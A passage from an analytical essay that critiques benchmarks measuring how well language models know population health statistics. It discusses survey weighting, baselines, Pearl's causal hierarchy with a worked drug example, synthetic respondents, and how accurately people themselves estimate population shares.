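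Neither study reports separately how often the models applied survey weights correctly. For shares, *LongDA* would detect that a model had ignored the weights only if they changed the answer by more than 1 percentage point. In the 2021–2023 NHANES, for example, Oh and colleagues found an adult diabetes rate of 14.9% without weights and 12.1% with them. The benchmark would accept only answers between 11.1% and 13.1%, so it would mark the unweighted figure wrong.

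*LongDA* also leaves out standard errors, which require the survey's clusters as well as its weights. An analysis of NHANES in *Design-Based Variance Estimation for Modern Heterogeneity-Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (2026) shows how much both can matter. It estimated the effect on insurance coverage of a US rule that lets young adults stay on a parent's health plan:

| | Estimated rise in coverage | Standard error | 95% interval |
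|---|---|---|---|
| No weights or clusters | 6.5 points | 3.5 | −0.2 to 13.3 |
| Weights only | 9.6 points | 3.7 | 2.3 to 17.0 |
| Weights and full survey design | 9.6 points | 4.4 | 0.6 to 18.7 |

A program that ignored the weights would have found no clear effect. One that used the weights but ignored the clusters would have given the right estimate but understated its uncertainty, and *LongDA* would have marked its answer correct.

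## What survey-based benchmarks can and cannot show

People take low benchmark scores to mean that models don't know population statistics, that their information about groups is useless, and that their answers about causes are unreliable. They might take a high score to mean that a model can replace a survey. The scores support some of these conclusions better than others.

### Low scores and ignorance

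In Plečko and colleagues' benchmark, question-answer prompting produced the lowest scores, with no model averaging more than 22 out of 100. Each question is about one unspecified person, so a model could encode the right share and still put nearly all its probability on the more likely answer. If 10% of every group have an illness, a model that always gives "no" a 99% probability is 9 points off and scores 10. A model that always gives "no" a 100% probability scores 0 because its answers match the 0/1 baseline, even if it encodes the exact share.

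This defence applies to instruction-tuned models, which often give extreme probabilities, but not to the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested. Those models gave each answer option almost the same probability when results were averaged over different orderings of the options.

Other studies confirm that a model can state population shares accurately but misrepresent them when it simulates individuals. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (2024), GPT generated samples of US residents with too many Black people and too many highly educated people, even when it could state the population shares accurately. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared asking a model for the whole distribution of answers to political questions with having it simulate individuals. Asking for the distribution gave a more accurate average in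 72.7% of 1,680 cases. It also reproduced the spread of answers better.

Even with likelihood prompting, where the model gives the probability directly, the best average scores were only 41 on tasks with one characteristic and 33 on tasks with several. Rounding explains little of this. A model that always chose the correct five-point range would typically be off by about 1.25 percentage points, which would lower its score for an illness that affects 10% of people from 100 to about 88. Having to choose among 22 lettered options may explain more, but Plečko and colleagues did not test letting models write a percentage instead.

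The low scores from both methods make it likely, but not certain, that these models lacked accurate population shares. A patient who asks a chatbot about a risk gets a wrong number whether the model lacks the right one or fails to produce it. The difference matters more to developers, because better prompting can help only if the model contains the information.

### Scoring below the population average

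GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the best models in the benchmark, scored below the mean baseline of 46. Plečko and colleagues take this to confirm that current models lack robust knowledge of real distributions. But the baseline takes its average from the survey, while a model has to estimate it, so a model can get the difference between two groups exactly right and still score below the baseline because its estimate of the overall average is wrong.

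A model can also score worse than the baseline by exaggerating a real difference between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have diabetes rates of 9% and 11%. A model that answers 5% and 15% is off by 4 points for each group, even though it correctly identifies the group at higher risk. The baseline, which gives the overall average of 10% for both groups, is off by only 1 point.

The mean baseline is a reasonable comparison because people usually ask about a group to learn how it differs from the average, which is easy to find in health agencies' publications. Someone who looked up the national rate and ignored age, sex and income, as the baseline does, would get more accurate figures across the benchmark's tasks than someone who asked GPT-4.1.

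*Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, found a similar weakness. In predicting how much people would buy, no model beat a baseline that ignored the conditions described in each question. The models' average answers looked close to people's, so a researcher who checked only averages would have missed the problem. However, the best models beat every baseline at predicting which brand people would choose.

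A score below the mean baseline is good evidence that a model's group estimates are a poor substitute for the published average, but the model may still have some information about the groups.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Surveys describe people as they are, but many health questions concern what would happen if something changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides questions into three levels:

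- Association, or seeing: how does one fact change the probability of another?
- Intervention, or doing: what would happen if someone acted?
- Counterfactuals, or imagining: what would have happened if someone had acted differently?

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. For 10,000 patients, their example works out as follows:

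| | Took the drug | Of these, survived | Did not take it | Of these, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| Total | 2,900 | 2,150 (74%) | 7,100 | 2,270 (32%) |

The drug looks very effective in observational data, because 74% of the people who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not.

Giving patients the drug does more harm than good. If doctors gave it to everyone, only the 2,500 resistant patients (25%) would survive. If they gave it to nobody, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others would survive, or 40% overall. The drug looks good in the first comparison because most people who take it are resistant.

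At the level of imagining, a relative might ask whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. Of the 4,830 patients who died untreated, only the 105 resistant ones, about 2%, would have survived with the drug. No experiment can check this directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

A survey that recorded only who took the drug and who survived would supply the first comparison and neither of the others.

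### From survey shares to causal answers

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that in almost any system of causes, information from one level leaves some questions at higher levels open (the Causal Hierarchy Theorem). In one of their examples, half of all patients take a treatment, and the recovery rate is 50% both for those who take it and for those who don't. The treatment may do nothing, but the data would look the same if a quarter of all patients needed the treatment to recover and happened not to take it. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

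Plečko and colleagues use the theorem to argue that their benchmark also casts doubt on models' causal answers. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Observational data alone do not determine what would happen if someone acted, or what would have happened otherwise.
2. Causal assumptions alone, such as a diagram of what affects what, do not determine it either.
3. The models' distributions differ from the true ones.
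4. Therefore, nothing guarantees that the models' causal answers are valid, even if their causal assumptions are correct.

The theorem establishes the first premise. The second is reasonable even without the theorem, because a diagram can show that a drug affects survival without showing by how much. The benchmark supports the third for the models it tested.

The conclusion follows, but a model may still answer causal questions correctly without a guarantee. By the same reasoning, there would be no guarantee for a model whose shares were off by a tenth of a percentage point, or for an epidemiologist using a survey with ordinary sampling error. How much an error matters depends on its size. In the drug example, suppose a researcher knows which patients are resistant and estimates the four survival rates in the table. Treating everyone instead of nobody actually lowers survival by 15 points.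 If each estimated rate is within 5 points of the truth, the estimated loss will be between 6 and 21 points, so the drug will still look harmful. With errors of up to 10 points, it could look slightly beneficial.

The argument also leaves out another source of causal answers, the reports of randomised trials in a model's training text, which describe the effects of interventions. A model could correctly state that a drug lowers survival from 40% to 25% without any information about who normally takes it. Bareinboim and colleagues caution against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible.

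A better argument for doubting the models' causal knowledge uses Pearl's point that anyone who could answer every question about interventions could also answer every question about observations, because not intervening is one of the options. A model that gets population shares wrong therefore can't have complete and correct causal information. This supports the statement by Plečko and colleagues that the models' causal knowledge is "limited", although limited knowledge may still include the effect that a particular user asks about. They go too far in the abstract when they deny that the models contain any observational knowledge. In the results, they acknowledge "some access" to it, because the models scored above zero.

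The benchmark is most relevant to methods that use a model's estimated shares as an input. For example, a researcher may need the probability that each kind of patient receives a treatment in order to compare treated and untreated patients fairly. If a language model supplies that probability, any error in it carries directly into the estimated treatment effect.

### Replacing a survey

A score close to 100 would show only that a model can reproduce figures that surveys have already collected, some of which may have been in its training text. It would not show that the model can estimate something nobody has measured, and finding that out is the main reason to run a survey. People may still be tempted to replace surveys with such a model, because it would be fast and cheap, and fewer and fewer people agree to take part in surveys.

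On existing survey questions, even a few real respondents can be more informative than a model. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models' average answers with those of random samples of World Values Survey respondents. The average from a sample of 16 people was closer to the true average than the model's in more than 86% of cases, and the average from a sample of 128 was closer in 97.6%. If the models had been as accurate as 16 respondents, the sample would have been closer only about half the time. Small samples that over-represented one group, such as people of a certain age or social class, were also more accurate on average than the models.

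*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) compares a model to a call centre staffed by a fixed number of people drawn at random from the population, one of whom answers each query. However many queries a researcher sends, the answers can't provide more information than those people have. With 50 people, an estimate of a share near 50% would have a standard error of at least 7 percentage points, even if the researcher generated a million synthetic respondents.

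A model's accuracy on one topic is also poor evidence of its accuracy on another. Da Silva and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the groups models favoured varied arbitrarily between models and topics. Correcting a model's errors on smoking could therefore make its estimates of drinking worse.

A model can also reproduce survey totals accurately but get the relationships between variables wrong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models. A researcher who relied on the simulated answers would conclude that politics largely determines whether people trust banks.

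Populations also change after a model's training ends. A model can't detect the spread of a new drug from older text, and if it finds a figure for the drug's use by searching the web, someone must have collected that figure first. Replacing surveys with models would remove the source of the figures that keep models up to date.

A model's accuracy is hardest to check for small groups, such as the transgender people in Keough's audit, because surveys reach too few of their members. Researchers are also most tempted to replace survey data with a model's estimates for these groups, for the same reason. A high average score across larger groups would not show that the model was right about small ones.

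Models can still be useful alongside surveys. Renda and colleagues showed that a model's estimate can improve a very small sample, and *Beyond Averages* recommends using simulated answers to explore relative patterns. A researcher could use these answers to choose which questions to ask real people.

### Other countries and newer models

All ten datasets in the benchmark describe the United States. Models will probably do worse on countries that appear less often in their training text. WorldBench (2024) tested models on World Bank statistics for individual countries. According to the summary in *BRoverbs* (2025), error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa.

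*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) tested how models rank places around the world. The models ranked many places correctly, and their errors were systematic but not severe. They ranked places in Africa and India too low on population density, and parts of South and South-East Asia too low on infant mortality.

The gap also appears in *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual knowledge drawn from Wikipedia. Models of every family and size did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. This is only indirect evidence about population statistics, because the questions ask for lists of facts. Also, 78% of the questions are about North America, so the results for other continents are based on far fewer questions.

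These studies compare places, not the groups within them. A model could get Kenya's diabetes rate right but be wrong about how it varies with age. The regional statistics for Germany, the UK and the EU that Buckmann and colleagues tested have the same limitation.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem will apply to every future model, but researchers need to test again, for each new model, the premise that its population shares are wrong.

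### How well people estimate population shares

A score of 33 or 41 would be easier to interpret if people had answered the same questions. Plečko and colleagues did not test any people, but other researchers have measured how well the public estimates similar figures. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, asked about 600 adults for 25 statistics about Britain, 24 of them percentages. Here are some of the average guesses, with the scores that the benchmark's printed formula would give them:

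| Share of British adults | Average guess | True share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarians | 14% | 14% | 98 |
| Car owners | 63% | 66% | 81 |
| University graduates | 37% | 21% | 25 |
| Smokers | 33% | 14% | 0 |
| With private health insurance | 30% | 11% | 0 |
| Home owners | 43% | 63% | 0 |
| Claiming state benefits | 29% | 53% | 0 |

Across all 24 percentages, the average score would be about 27, and 13 of the scores would be zero. The models' scores may therefore be no worse than ordinary people's. But the comparison is rough, because the British questions are about the whole population, while the benchmark questions are about groups within a population. Only 71 of the participants gave British as their only nationality, so many may have known little about Britain.

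People especially overestimate the size of small groups. In YouGov polls, Americans guessed, on average, that 21% of adults are transgender, when the true figure is 0.6%. In *Identity and inequality misperceptions, demographic determinants and efficacy of corrective measures*, people in the UK and Germany put the Muslim share of the population at about 21%, when the actual figure was about 5%. Members of minorities also tend to overestimate the size of their own group, according to earlier research reviewed in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026).

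More educated people aren't necessarily better at estimating public opinion. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that people with doctorates were off by 27 points on average and people who had not finished high school by 28.

Researchers disagree about whether such errors reflect what people believe. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to uncertainty: when people are unsure, they shift their numerical answers towards the size they would expect a group to have. Someone might correctly sense that a group is tiny and still write 15%. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) argues that people also notice and remember members of rare groups more, and so really do perceive those groups as more common. A language model's wrong figures can likewise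 come from missing information or from how the model expresses the information it has.

The right human standard for judging a model's accuracy depends on how the model will be used. For someone who would otherwise guess, the model only has to be more accurate than that person's guess. A clinic could look up a published table or ask an epidemiologist, so a model would have to be much more accurate to be worth using there.

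### A more decisive test

A more decisive test would specify the country and year and put each question to every model in several wordings and answer formats, including one where the model writes a percentage with a decimal place. If a model gave the same wrong percentage every time, the wording or format would be unlikely to explain the error.

The test would score the overall rate separately from the differences between groups. In half the runs, the researchers would tell the model the true overall rate. If the model still did worse than the mean baseline in those runs, the cause would be its adjustments for each group rather than a wrong overall rate.

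The correct answers would come partly from surveys completed after the model's training, and partly from statistics for combinations of characteristics that no agency had published. Each group would need enough respondents for a meaningful comparison. Estimating a share of about 10% with a standard error of 1 percentage point requires 900 respondents, or more if the survey samples people in clusters.

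Members of the public and epidemiologists would answer the same questions, with and without a few minutes of web search. The researchers would work out how many randomly chosen respondents it takes to match each model's accuracy. They would repeat the test with health surveys from countries at different income levels, using the same outcomes and age groups.

A test of the causal argument would pair questions about population shares with questions about effects measured in large randomised trials. For example, it might ask a model what share of adults in a certain group have high blood pressure, and how much a particular drug lowers their risk of a stroke. If models that estimated shares more accurately also estimated effects more accurately, that would support the link that Plečko and colleagues infer from the theorem. If models got the trial results right but the shares wrong, low benchmark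 scores would be a poor guide to how accurately they answer questions about treatment.
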